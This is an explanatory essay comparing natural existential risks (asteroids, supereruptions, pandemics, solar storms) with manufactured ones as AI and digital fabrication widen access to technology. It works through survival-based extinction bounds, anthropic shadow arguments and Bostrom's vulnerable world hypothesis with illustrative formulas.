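# Natural and manufactured existential risks when AI can help design or grow almost anything

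## What counts as a natural or manufactured existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Some of these risks are older than humanity, and researchers usually call them natural. A large asteroid could strike the Earth, or a supervolcano (a volcano capable of eruptions bigger than any in recorded history) could dim the sun for years and ruin harvests. Other risks come from things people make, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers usually call these anthropogenic, or manufactured.

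For most of the nuclear age, only a few governments could build anything capable of causing a worldwide disaster. Some writers expect that to change, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed the "vulnerable world hypothesis". AI systems already help with design work. If general-purpose machines become able to make anything from a design, many people could build very destructive things, and a handful with bad motives might be enough to cause a disaster. Would that make manufactured catastrophe a larger worry than asteroids and supervolcanoes, and what can anyone do about each?

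In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study by the research institute RAND for the US government, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) expect the risk from asteroids, comets and supervolcanoes to hold steady or fall over the next decade, and the risk from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change to rise because of human activity. They also lean towards a rise for AI, but are too uncertain to say how large. These trends don't show how large each risk is, since a tiny risk can rise for a long time and stay tiny. The evidence is also uneven, because geologists can count old craters and ash layers, whereas Willis and colleagues found little evidence of any kind for estimating the chance of a pandemic from an engineered pathogen.

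### Extinction, catastrophe and the numbers in between

Bostrom, whose work prompted much of the academic research on the subject, defined an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition can include outcomes in which nobody dies. Toby Ord, a philosopher who follows Bostrom here, gives the example of a world permanently under totalitarian rule. The US Congress adopted a narrower definition in 2022. In the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, existential risk means only the potential for human extinction, which excludes Ord's example. Definitions of extinction also vary, and some researchers treat humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain.

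A global catastrophe is an event that gravely damages civilisation worldwide, whether or not people recover. Congress's definition includes no number, but researchers usually give one. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of which regions could best withstand such an event, gives the common figure as the death of at least 10% of the world's people within months to years. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing note for the United Nations disaster office, also uses 10%. It describes the figure as arbitrary and mentions a rival proposal of 25% together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food.

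The usual threshold of 10% of the world's roughly 8 billion people is 800 million deaths. Stauffer and colleagues put the toll of COVID-19 at between 6 and 20 million. The threshold is thus roughly 40 to 130 times the toll of the worst pandemic in a century.

These thresholds matter most when someone compares two studies. Suppose a team estimates a 1% chance per year (an invented figure) that a deliberately released pathogen kills at least 100,000 people. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) reasoned from the long survival of the human genus that natural causes probably have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance per year of ending humanity. The ratio of these estimates, at least 8,700, doesn't show how much greater the manufactured extinction risk is, because the first estimate includes disasters that kill as few as 100,000 people,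 or one eighty-thousandth of humanity. The team did not estimate the chance that everyone else would die too.

Asteroids show how far the threshold alone can move a figure. Willis and colleagues give these rough return periods, meaning the average time between events of a given size:

| Asteroid diameter | Scale of devastation | Return period | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 metres | A city | 100 years | 1 in 100 |
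| About 300 metres | A country | 100,000 years | 1 in 100,000 |
| About 3,000 metres | The globe | 10 million years | 1 in 10 million |

A study of 100,000-death events would count a 30-metre object that hit a large city, and many 300-metre objects, while a study of extinction would count at most the largest objects. Most small objects fall over sea or empty land, so the true rate of 100,000-death impacts is well below 1 in 100 per year, but it is still far above 1 in 10 million. The two studies would therefore give very different rates for the same hazard. An apparent 8,700-fold gap between a pathogen study and an extinction study could likewise come in large part from their different thresholds. A fair comparison needs either one threshold for both or an estimate of how fast the probability falls as the death toll rises.

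### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers split risk into three parts, and the UN disaster office's guide, PreventionWeb's *Hazard*, writes the split as a product:

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury or damage. Exposure is the people, buildings and other assets within its reach. Vulnerability covers the conditions that make them more likely to be harmed by the hazard, such as weak buildings or an empty grain store.

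Willis and colleagues put the hazard of a supereruption, meaning its yearly chance, at 6.7 in 100,000, or about one every 15,000 years. Suppose the cooling afterwards cuts harvests everywhere, so that all 8 billion people are exposed, and 10% of them die. The toll is 800 million, which meets the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, and the long-run average is about 54,000 deaths a year (0.000067 × 800 million). Now suppose food stocks and continued trade hold the deaths to 1%. The hazard is unchanged, but the toll drops to 80 million, which is below the threshold, and the long-run average falls to about 5,400 a year. Both percentages are invented, and the real one is hard to estimate, but the example shows why a risk figure should include preparation.

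Something similar happened on a small scale in the Philippines in 1991. A typhoon arrived as Mount Pinatubo erupted and soaked the falling ash. Roofs collapsed under the weight of the wet ash, causing most of the 300 or so deaths directly associated with the eruption. These deaths had both natural causes, the ash and rain, and a manufactured one, the roofs.

Exposure to a natural hazard can grow even when the hazard itself doesn't change. In *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021) point out that globalisation has encouraged critical infrastructure to cluster, sometimes near volcanoes of only moderate size. They argue that an ordinary eruption near one of these clusters might have catastrophic knock-on effects. Solar storms are a purer case. Jehn and colleagues list them among the possible causes of a continent-wide loss of electric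 power, but the same storm would not have hurt anyone in a medieval village.

A risk is natural if its hazard does not come from human activity, even though how many people the hazard reaches, and how many of those it kills, depend heavily on what people have built and neglected. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) even list the lack of an asteroid defence programme as a vulnerability in its own right, one that exists by omission. They also accept that a few conceivable hazards, such as a physics experiment that made this region of space uninhabitable, are so extreme that exposure and vulnerability hardly matter.

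The split also helps resolve an apparent disagreement. Mani, Erwin and Johnson, in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, say that the risks of large eruptions and impacts have grown as societies became more complex, while Willis and colleagues expect those risks to stay level or shrink. Both can be right, because complexity may have raised vulnerability over centuries, and better asteroid tracking can still lower the risk within the next ten years.

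A manufactured risk is one whose hazard people create, by intent or by accident. Some risks, such as pandemics, are hard to classify because people can make natural outbreaks more likely. Willis and colleagues name encroachment on animal habitats as one way this happens. For pandemics, the label matters less than identifying where to intervene.

One important difference between natural and manufactured risks is that someone planning an attack can study the defences and look for a gap, whereas an asteroid's path doesn't depend on how well people have prepared. For attacks, an analyst therefore can't estimate hazard and vulnerability separately. Closing one gap may send the attacker to another, or it may stop the attack altogether if the attacker has few skills and only one plan.

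### Dual use, and the hope of making anything

A technology is dual use if people can use it for both beneficial and harmful purposes. Liu and colleagues give AI-enhanced surveillance as an example. Much the same software might help authorities catch someone engineering a pandemic, give a totalitarian government a precise list of people to repress, or expose hidden nuclear forces whose secrecy helps to deter a first strike.

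Nearly everything is dual use if the term is read loosely, even a kitchen knife, so calling something dual use doesn't settle whether to restrict it. That decision depends on how much harm a single misuse can do, how many legitimate users a restriction would burden, and whether people could do the same harm without the technology.

People who hoped to put general-purpose production in everyone's hands had its beneficial uses in mind. Neil Gershenfeld directs the Center for Bits and Atoms at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and teaches How To Make (Almost) Anything, a course on digital fabrication, in which computer-controlled machines turn a design file into an object. By MIT's account, Gershenfeld and his colleagues launched the center in 2001 and equipped a workshop to make objects at any scale, from atoms to buildings. They started the course because learning to use all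 the machines through existing classes would have taken a lifetime. Encyclopedia.pub dates the first class to 1998, while Cornell Alumni Magazine's *The Replicator Revolution* dates it to 2001, which fits MIT's order of events better.

Gershenfeld meant the course for a small group of research students, but 100 people turned up for 10 places, according to MIT's *Fab Lab*, a 2006 profile. In the same profile, he predicted that every home would soon have a desktop "personal fabricator" able to make any object its owner wanted, including another fabricator. Twenty years later, some homes have a 3D printer, but no machine that fits that description.

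The idea spread further through fab labs, which are shared workshops with digital fabrication machines. Gershenfeld created the first with Mel King, a civil rights activist who saw it as a way to strengthen communities. APS News' *Gershenfeld Hopes to Spearhead a Fab-ulous Revolution* (2006) describes labs in poor regions where people could build things they needed and could not otherwise get. MIT News reported that the network's annual meeting in the summer of 2015 drew participants from 78 countries. Gershenfeld (2014), in *Open and Collaborative*, stated the technical goal as fab labs that can make more fab labs, and so make themselves obsolete. He also asked how people would live "in a world where anyone can make (almost) anything". He was asking about work, education and play, but writers on catastrophic risk ask the same question out of different concerns.

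The geneticist George Church and colleagues then used the fab labs' teaching network for a biology course. According to Academany's *Bio Academy*, it ran in more than ten labs around the world from 2015 to 2018, then moved to MIT as How To Grow (Almost) Anything. The 2019 course page, MIT Media Lab's *How To Grow (Almost) Anything*, describes the class as new and invites both experienced enthusiasts and people with no background in the life sciences. Gonzalez writes in *How to Grow (Almost) Anything* that training in synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, still goes mostly to advanced students at wealthy institutions, and that the organisers wanted to open it to everyone.

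In MIT's *A global lab for teaching and practicing synthetic biology*, David Kong, one of the teachers, said the first curriculum relied on analogies with digital fabrication. Over the years, the teachers shifted it towards core laboratory skills. Working with living material apparently required more manual skill from students than sending a file to a laser cutter and collecting the part.

### Knowing, making and wanting

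Both courses exist because having designs and machines was not enough. MIT already had the workshop, but someone still had to teach people to use it. This matters for the argument about catastrophe, which treats three conditions as one even though they can change separately.

Someone can know a design without being able to make it or wanting to use it. Designs cost almost nothing to copy, and nobody can reliably recall one once it is out. Making the thing takes equipment, materials, money and time, and usually tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. As for motive, Liu and colleagues list the existence of "omnicidal" agents, people who would kill everyone if they could, among humanity's vulnerabilities. Such people are surely rare, but nobody knows how rare.

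"AI gives wider access" can mean that more people know a dangerous design or that more of those people can make it, and these changes can affect the risk very differently. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 people knows such a design, 1 in 1,000 of those could make it, and 1 in a million of those would want to use it. Out of 8 billion people, 8 million would know the design and 8,000 could make it. The expected number who would also want to use it is 0.008, which means a chance of less than 1% that any such person exists. If AI spread the design to ten times as many people and changed nothing else, the expected number would rise to 0.08. If AI instead let everyone who already knows the design make it, the expected number would rise to 8.

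The calculation treats the conditions as independent, but someone who badly wants to do harm will work to acquire the knowledge and skill, and years of laboratory training put a person among colleagues who might notice something wrong. It also counts individuals, although a group can pool its members' knowledge and skills. Eight people who are able and willing would not necessarily cause eight catastrophes, because attempts can fail and the outcome still depends on exposure and vulnerability.

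Causing an accident takes knowledge and ability but no ill will, so even a check that caught every would-be murderer would not prevent mistakes by well-meaning laboratories.

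## Estimating the chance that nature ends humanity

Judging whether manufactured risks are larger than natural ones requires an estimate of the natural ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues based theirs on how long people have already survived. A species that has lasted 200,000 years was probably not running a high risk every year, whatever the hazards were. There are no past extinctions of *Homo sapiens* to count, and adding up the known hazards doesn't work well, because the chance that any one of them would kill everybody is very uncertain and the list would omit hazards that nobody has discovered.

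### From a long survival to an upper bound

The model has one unknown, μ (the Greek letter mu), which is the yearly rate of extinction from all natural causes together. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume that μ is constant, a fair approximation for many groups of species in the fossil record. For small rates, μ is almost exactly the chance of dying out in a given year, and the chance of lasting t years is

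P(survive t years) = e^(−μt)

where e is about 2.718. The oldest fossils of anatomically modern humans in Ethiopia are roughly 200,000 years old, so take t = 200,000. If μ were 1 in a million, the chance of lasting this long would be e^(−0.2), or 82%. At 1 in 100,000 it would be 14%. At 1 in 10,000 it would be e^(−20), about 1 in 500 million, so anyone who believes in that rate must also believe that humanity has been absurdly lucky.

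Statisticians call the probability that a hypothesis gives to the known facts its likelihood. To get an upper bound, choose a likelihood so small that you would reject any rate that falls below it, set e^(−μt) equal to that cut-off, and solve for μ:

μ = −ln(cut-off) / t

A cut-off of one in ten gives 2.303 / 200,000, or 1 in 87,000 a year. A cut-off of one in a million gives 13.8 / 200,000, or about 1 in 14,000. Longer records give lower bounds:

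| Record of survival | Rate is likely below | Rate is almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 a year (0.11% a century) | 1 in 14,000 a year (0.7% a century) |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years, counting an older fossil from Morocco | 1 in 137,000 a year (0.07% a century) | 1 in 23,000 a year (0.4% a century) |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 a year (0.011% a century) | 1 in 140,000 a year (0.07% a century) |

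A likelihood of one in ten translates into a 10% chance that the true rate is higher if someone began by thinking all rates equally plausible. Someone who began with a strong belief that natural risk is high would need a longer survival record to change their mind.

The bounds for the genus need more caution than the others. *Homo* has lasted 2 million years, but several of its species, including *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals, went extinct. A genus with several species can survive the loss of one, whereas *Homo sapiens* is now the only species left. On the other hand, no earlier human species was nearly as numerous or widespread as ours.

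Other fossils offer a rough check. One of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for a typical species. The median human or near-human species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. These figures all imply a yearly extinction risk well below the 1 in 87,000 bound. The mammal figure is slightly above the tightest bound, 1 in 870,000, so it supports that bound less well, though other mammal estimates are much lower.

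### Whether survivors would always find a safe past

Only survivors can study their own past, and this may make the past look safer than it was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) named this problem and gave a simple model of it. Suppose a huge eruption has a 50% chance of happening in some long period, and people have a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 200 planets like Earth, 100 have the eruption, and people survive on 10 of them. People also survive on the 100 planets that have no eruption. Only 10 of the 110 planets with survivors, or 9%, have an eruption in their geological record, while the true chance was 50%, or 5.5 times as high.

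Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far an effect like this could distort their bound. They added a second waiting time, for how long a species takes to produce observers, meaning individuals able to date fossils and do this sort of calculation. They then worked out how likely a 200,000-year record would be among only those species that produce observers before dying out. They tried four versions of the wait:

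- **Single step:** observers appear after one chance event, such as a mutation that makes complex language possible, and the event is equally likely in every year.
- **Rising rate:** one chance event is still enough, but it becomes likelier with time, perhaps because the population grows.
- **Several steps:** a series of chance events has to happen in order.
- **Fixed wait:** observers appear after a set number of years and never sooner.

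In the single-step version, the distortion is greatest when the average time for observers to appear is extremely long. The likelihood then approaches (1 + μt)e^(−μt) instead of e^(−μt). This raises the bounds by less than a factor of two, from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000 and from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

The distortion is limited because observers on a dangerous planet have to appear early or not at all. Suppose a species can expect to last 1,000 years, and observers take a million years to appear on average. Almost every such species dies out before producing observers. The rare exceptions produce them after about 1,000 years on average, because few such species survive much longer. Their scientists would therefore find a short past, unlike the long one ours have found.

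The rising-rate and several-step versions behave in much the same way unless their settings make it almost impossible for observers to appear early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had to assume 16 successive steps before a 200,000-year record would be expected at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year. With those settings, the chance of observers appearing in the first 10,000 years was below one in a trillion.

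A fixed wait does weaken the bound. If observers always take τ years to appear, the likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t−τ)), and only the years after τ count as evidence. With a wait of 195,000 years, only 5,000 years of the record count, and the "likely" bound rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 2,200 a year, or 4.5% a century. With a wait of the full 200,000 years, there is no bound.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed wait implausible because chance affects nearly every biological and cultural process. Anyone who uses it to defend an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year must already accept that humanity survived against odds of about 1 in 500 million (the paper gives 1 in 200 million, but e^(−20) is smaller). It would be odd to accept that much luck and also insist that language, writing and science could not have come early by chance. Archaeology also suggests that the timing varied.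 Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, but these became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This evidence is indirect, because making art is far from being able to date fossils, but a gap of more than 100,000 years is hard to reconcile with a strict timetable.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed. A Martian who learned the whole history of life on Earth would exist whether or not humans had died out, so she could take their 200,000 years of survival at face value. A human who knows the same history differs only in knowing "I am the human", and Thomas sees no reason for that to change the estimate of μ.

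The mathematics supports him if we include everything we know, which is that humans have lasted 200,000 years and became observers within that time. The probability of both is e^(−μt) multiplied by the chance that a surviving species produces observers in time. That chance doesn't depend on the extinction rate μ, so it cancels when we compare one rate with another. We therefore get the original bound even if observers take a fixed time to appear.

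The main dispute is whether to treat the existence of human observers as evidence about the risk or to take it for granted before looking at the evidence. Thomas treats it as evidence, and acknowledges that part of his case rests on contested principles about how to reason when the number of people who ever live depends on chance. The dispute makes little practical difference, because even for someone who rejects his argument, the bound moves very far only if they also believe in a nearly fixed wait.

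### Extinction and collapse

A bigger worry is that the people who survived those 200,000 years lived very differently from people today. Baum (2022) argues in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that we can learn little from their survival about how a connected global civilisation would cope with the same hazards. For most of that time, humans were scattered foragers. An eruption that ruined food supplies in one region might have left groups elsewhere unharmed, and nobody depended on a power grid or on grain from another continent.

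Modern conditions can also lower the risk, because far more people live in far more places, with food stores, medicine and scientific warning of hazards. Baum accepts this but argues that humanity's earlier record can't settle which changes matter more. He gives the example of a future population with no subsistence farmers. If civilisation collapsed and subsistence farming were the only way to live, a hazard that foragers had survived many times might kill everyone.

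Civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old, so most of the record covers foragers and also contains no information about the risk that civilisation collapses. The bound is therefore incomplete even for existential risk alone, which includes a permanent collapse.

Baum handles this with a weight, w, equal to the long-term loss from a collapse divided by the long-term loss from extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a natural collapse is 100 times as likely as natural extinction and w is 0.05. Collapse then accounts for five times as much expected loss as extinction (100 × 0.05), so a bound on extinction risk leaves out most of the expected loss. If w is 0.0001, collapse adds only 1% to the expected loss from extinction. The true value of w depends largely on whether survivors would rebuild. Bostrom and Ord think they very probably would, while Baum and several co-authors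 were less optimistic in an earlier paper. Baum gives a reason to distrust low totals for natural risk, but he doesn't offer a total of his own because he doesn't estimate the probability of a natural collapse.

### What a short record can show

Manufactured risks have a much shorter record. To compare the two, Baum uses a rule from engineering for failures that have never happened. If n years have passed without a failure, the rule estimates the yearly probability as

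P = 1 / (3n)

This is a single best guess, unlike the bounds above. For 200,000 years without natural extinction, it gives 1 in 600,000 a year, or about 0.2% per thousand years. For the 77 years between the first nuclear weapon in 1945 and Baum's paper, it gives 1 in 231 a year, or about 0.4%. The second annual estimate is about 2,600 times the first.

That ratio is just 200,000 divided by 77, so it contains no information about nuclear weapons. The rule would give the same 0.4% chance of ending humanity for any other invention of 1945, even a harmless one. For the collapse of civilisation, it would give 1 in 30,000 a year if we count from 10,000 years ago, and 1 in 600 if we count from 200 years ago on the grounds that earlier civilisation was too different to include.

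The likelihood method makes the limits of a short record clearer. By 2026, humanity has survived 81 years with nuclear weapons. If the extinction rate were 2.8% a year, the chance of surviving that long would be 10%, which counts against that rate but is not low enough to rule it out. If the rate were 1 in a million a year, the chance would be above 99.99%. The record is therefore compatible with both a high risk and a tiny one, and narrowing the range requires other evidence.

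Snyder-Beattie and colleagues roughly estimate the risk of extinction from nuclear war. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If 0.1% of nuclear wars led to extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. The estimate is only as reliable as Kennedy's guess and the assumed 0.1%, and they acknowledge that estimates of manufactured risk rely far more on speculation. Still, it is somewhat informative because it depends on what happened in 1962, not just on how recently someone invented the bomb.

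### Pandemics and solar storms

The bound applies only to hazards whose risk has stayed level or fallen, which may not be true of natural pandemics. Manheim (2018) argues in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk* that their probability is more uncertain than earlier analyses allowed, partly because the risk changes over time. A lethal disease in the Stone Age might have wiped out one isolated group and stopped there, leaving nothing for archaeologists to find. The same disease could now spread by plane. During the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a respiratory disease, one person in a Hong Kong hotel infected ten others, six of whom took international flights. Madhav and colleagues report that outbreaks followed within days in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto.

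Population growth has also brought people into more contact with wildlife, and intensive farming gives diseases another route from animals to people. Vaccines and public health measures reduce the risk. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) simulated many possible outbreaks because the historical record contains few large ones. They estimated a 2 to 3% chance each year of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, and an average of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics. Their model excludes laboratory accidents and deliberate releases.

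Such averages depend heavily on rare disasters. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, a critique published in 2025, points out that including the 1918 influenza raises another team's estimate almost tenfold, to 3.3 million deaths a year. That pandemic predated antibiotics, so the same virus might kill a smaller share of people today.

A 2 to 3% yearly chance of another pandemic like COVID-19 is consistent with the bound, which covers only extinction. To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach almost everyone and either kill or sterilise nearly all of them. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of extinction, though one might contribute alongside other disasters. The worst historical case it cites is the epidemics that followed European colonisation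 of the Americas, which left survivors even though, by one estimate, they killed 90% of the indigenous population.

The bound is still useful for testing claims about pandemics. Suppose someone says that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. If the risk for our ancestors was at most 1 in 14,000, the claim requires modern conditions to have made it at least 14 times as high. If the risk was at most 1 in 870,000, they must have made it at least 870 times as high. Air travel and crowded cities might have done something like that, but the person making the claim would need to explain an increase of that size.

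Most solar storms are harmless without electrical technology. In 1859, a storm known as the Carrington event disrupted telegraphs. Estimates of how often storms that large occur range from once a century to once every 500 years. The studies Baum reviews disagree widely about the effects of a repeat today, with estimates of up to trillions of dollars in damage and recovery times of several years. They don't suggest that civilisation would collapse, but apparently nobody has studied that question directly.

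There is also evidence of still more extreme solar events in 660 BCE, 775 CE and 994 CE. Humanity survived all three, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how a similar event would affect modern power networks and satellites. Humanity's survival is more relevant to the risk of a flare strong enough to cause mass extinction by damaging the atmosphere, because foragers would have been vulnerable too. One proposed rate is once every 20 million years, but astronomers disagree about whether the Sun can produce such flares at all.

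Solar activity can also cause harm by setting off a false alarm. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with the radar at an American missile-warning station in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it before an attack. Weapons would have caused nearly all the deaths in a war that began this way, even though the trigger was natural.

### Using the bound

The bound is most useful for checking claims about natural extinction. A 2% chance of it this century, for example, is about 1 in 5,000 a year. At that rate, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been roughly e^(−40), or less than 1 in 100 million billion. The 2% estimate can be right only if modern conditions have made natural hazards far more lethal. If the present risk of extinction is more than twice the historical bound on natural risk, most of it must come from human circumstances, and planners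 should look there for ways to reduce it. The bound also covers undiscovered hazards, provided that our ancestors faced them too.

This figure is an upper bound on the chance that nature ends humanity, so it should not go into a budget as the estimated risk from asteroids or eruptions, which could be far lower. It does not limit the chance that a natural event kills 10% of humanity or causes a collapse. It also cannot show that manufactured risk is high, because manufactured risk could be even smaller. Spending on natural hazards could be worthwhile even if the figure were very low, since a cheap measure against a small risk can be worth more than an expensive one that barely reduces a large risk.

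## Testing the claim that wide access to technology makes catastrophe likely

Humanity's long survival is evidence that the hazards our ancestors faced are unlikely to wipe us out, but it is not evidence that future inventions will be safe. One of those inventions might let ordinary people cause mass destruction. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) is the best-known version of this worry.

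### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls but no black one so far, which he attributes to luck.

To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines a different history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea. Governments could have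 closed physics departments or confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden a supply. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities in this "easy nukes" world.

His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

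- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop of more than 50% in world output that lasts over a decade. In a population of 8 billion, 15% is 1.2 billion deaths, which is 50% more than the usual threshold for a global catastrophe but far short of extinction. He leaves the hypothesis open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

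He classes "easy nukes" as a Type-1 vulnerability. His other types don't need an apocalyptic residual. In Type 2a, powerful actors have strong incentives to use a destructive ability, for example because whoever strikes first wins. In Type 2b, a great many people each have a reason to do slight damage that adds up to a disaster, as in a much worse version of global warming. In Type 0, a technology has a hidden danger and causes devastation by accident.

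Bostrom argues that a general ability to survive black balls would require far stronger policing and global governance. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he considers them well known. The economist Robin Hanson objected to this in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post about an early version of Bostrom's paper. Hanson wants people to look for unnoticed drawbacks, and he worries that rules written for extreme, improbable cases turn out badly. The physicist Michael Nielsen also doubts that ubiquitous surveillance would do more good than harm. These objections are serious, especially since permanent totalitarian rule would itself be an existential catastrophe. But they are objections to the remedy, and the risk could be high even if every remedy were bad.

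### The argument as a formula

The access argument needs five premises:

1. Some technology can cause a global catastrophe.
2. Many people are able to use it.
3. Some of them would.
4. A few successes are enough.
5. Defences don't keep up.

If one success is enough, and people act independently, the chance of a catastrophe in a given year is

P = 1 − e^(−Nqs)

where N is the number of capable people, q is the yearly chance that any one of them tries, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Each person has a chance qs of causing the catastrophe that year. The chance that nobody does is (1 − qs)^N, which is almost exactly e^(−Nqs) when qs is small. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, published an equivalent formula while estimating how long civilisations survive.

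The numbers in this example are invented. If 100,000 people are capable, each has a 1 in 10 million chance of trying in a given year, and one attempt in ten succeeds, then Nqs is 0.001 and the risk is 0.1% a year. If 10 million people become capable and nothing else changes, Nqs is 0.1 and the risk is about 9.5% a year. The ten-year risk is 1% in the first case and 63% in the second.

The newcomers might not resemble the original group, however. They may have less interest in causing harm, or less skill. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) extends Sotos's formula to groups with different probabilities. For small probabilities, this amounts to working out Nqs for each group and adding up the results:

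| Case | Total Nqs | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 capable people | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10 million, all like the first 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million, with newcomers a tenth as likely to try | 0.011 | 1.1% |
| 10 million, with newcomers a tenth as likely to try and a tenth as likely to succeed | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| 10 million, all alike, with defences that cut s from 0.1 to 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

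The same hundredfold increase in access can multiply the risk by almost a hundred or only double it. If everyone is alike, defences must make success a hundred times less likely to cancel the increase completely.

### Whether such a technology is possible

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) uses the term "recipes for ruin" for simple, cheap and immensely destructive methods that governments could hardly control. Nobody has shown that one exists. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that, even without stronger policing, civilisation is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its end almost inevitable. Neither hypothesis can be tested in the usual way, because both concern every technology people might ever invent.

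People can look at how often nature has surprised experts. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew a great deal about explosives, said that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, and the idea of one consuming the whole landscape would sound absurd until someone understood the chemistry, after which it would be easy to start. He has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows how a civilisation could live beside such a danger without suspecting it.

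Nielsen argues that a catastrophe could be easy to cause deliberately even if it has never happened by chance during the Earth's long history. Matter can be arranged in so many ways that chance has tried only a minute fraction of them, whereas a person who understands the subject can search where success is likely. The historical bound on natural extinction therefore gives very little information about the risk from things that people design.

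The danger of a technology also depends on the conditions around it. Whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity, and fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade. A technology that would be a black ball in one decade could therefore be a manageable problem in a later one.

### Whether many people would be able to use it

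Hanson had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with bombs, germs or computer hacking, though many people say they can. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people now than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who saw no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. Sandberg found that weapons became enormously more lethal up to the hydrogen bomb, but that the heavier ones need large support teams.

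This is good evidence against the claim that access to means of mass destruction has already widened greatly, but weaker evidence about the future, because a new technology can arrive suddenly. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" world, a chart of the damage done by individuals would have looked reassuring until someone discovered an easy way to make nuclear weapons.

Capable people are also easy to overcount. In Sotos's model, a person counts only if they can make or obtain the weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale. Nuclear weapon designs are comparatively well known, but he estimates that only about two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, could end civilisation with nuclear weapons.

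He is much less strict about biotechnology than about nuclear weapons. He supposes that someone will discover a genetic technique that could end civilisation, and estimates that about 180,000 people could exploit it, because that many scientists published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a 1 in 10 million chance per year of ending civilisation, civilisation's median survival time would be about 39 years (0.7 divided by 0.018). But the technique is hypothetical, and publishing papers doesn't show that someone could make a weapon and deliver it. The number of people who could end civilisation with biotechnology today might be zero by the definition he uses for nuclear weapons.

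### Whether anyone would use it

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He bases the figure on the variety of human character rather than on a survey, arguing that a few people will do almost anything out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity.

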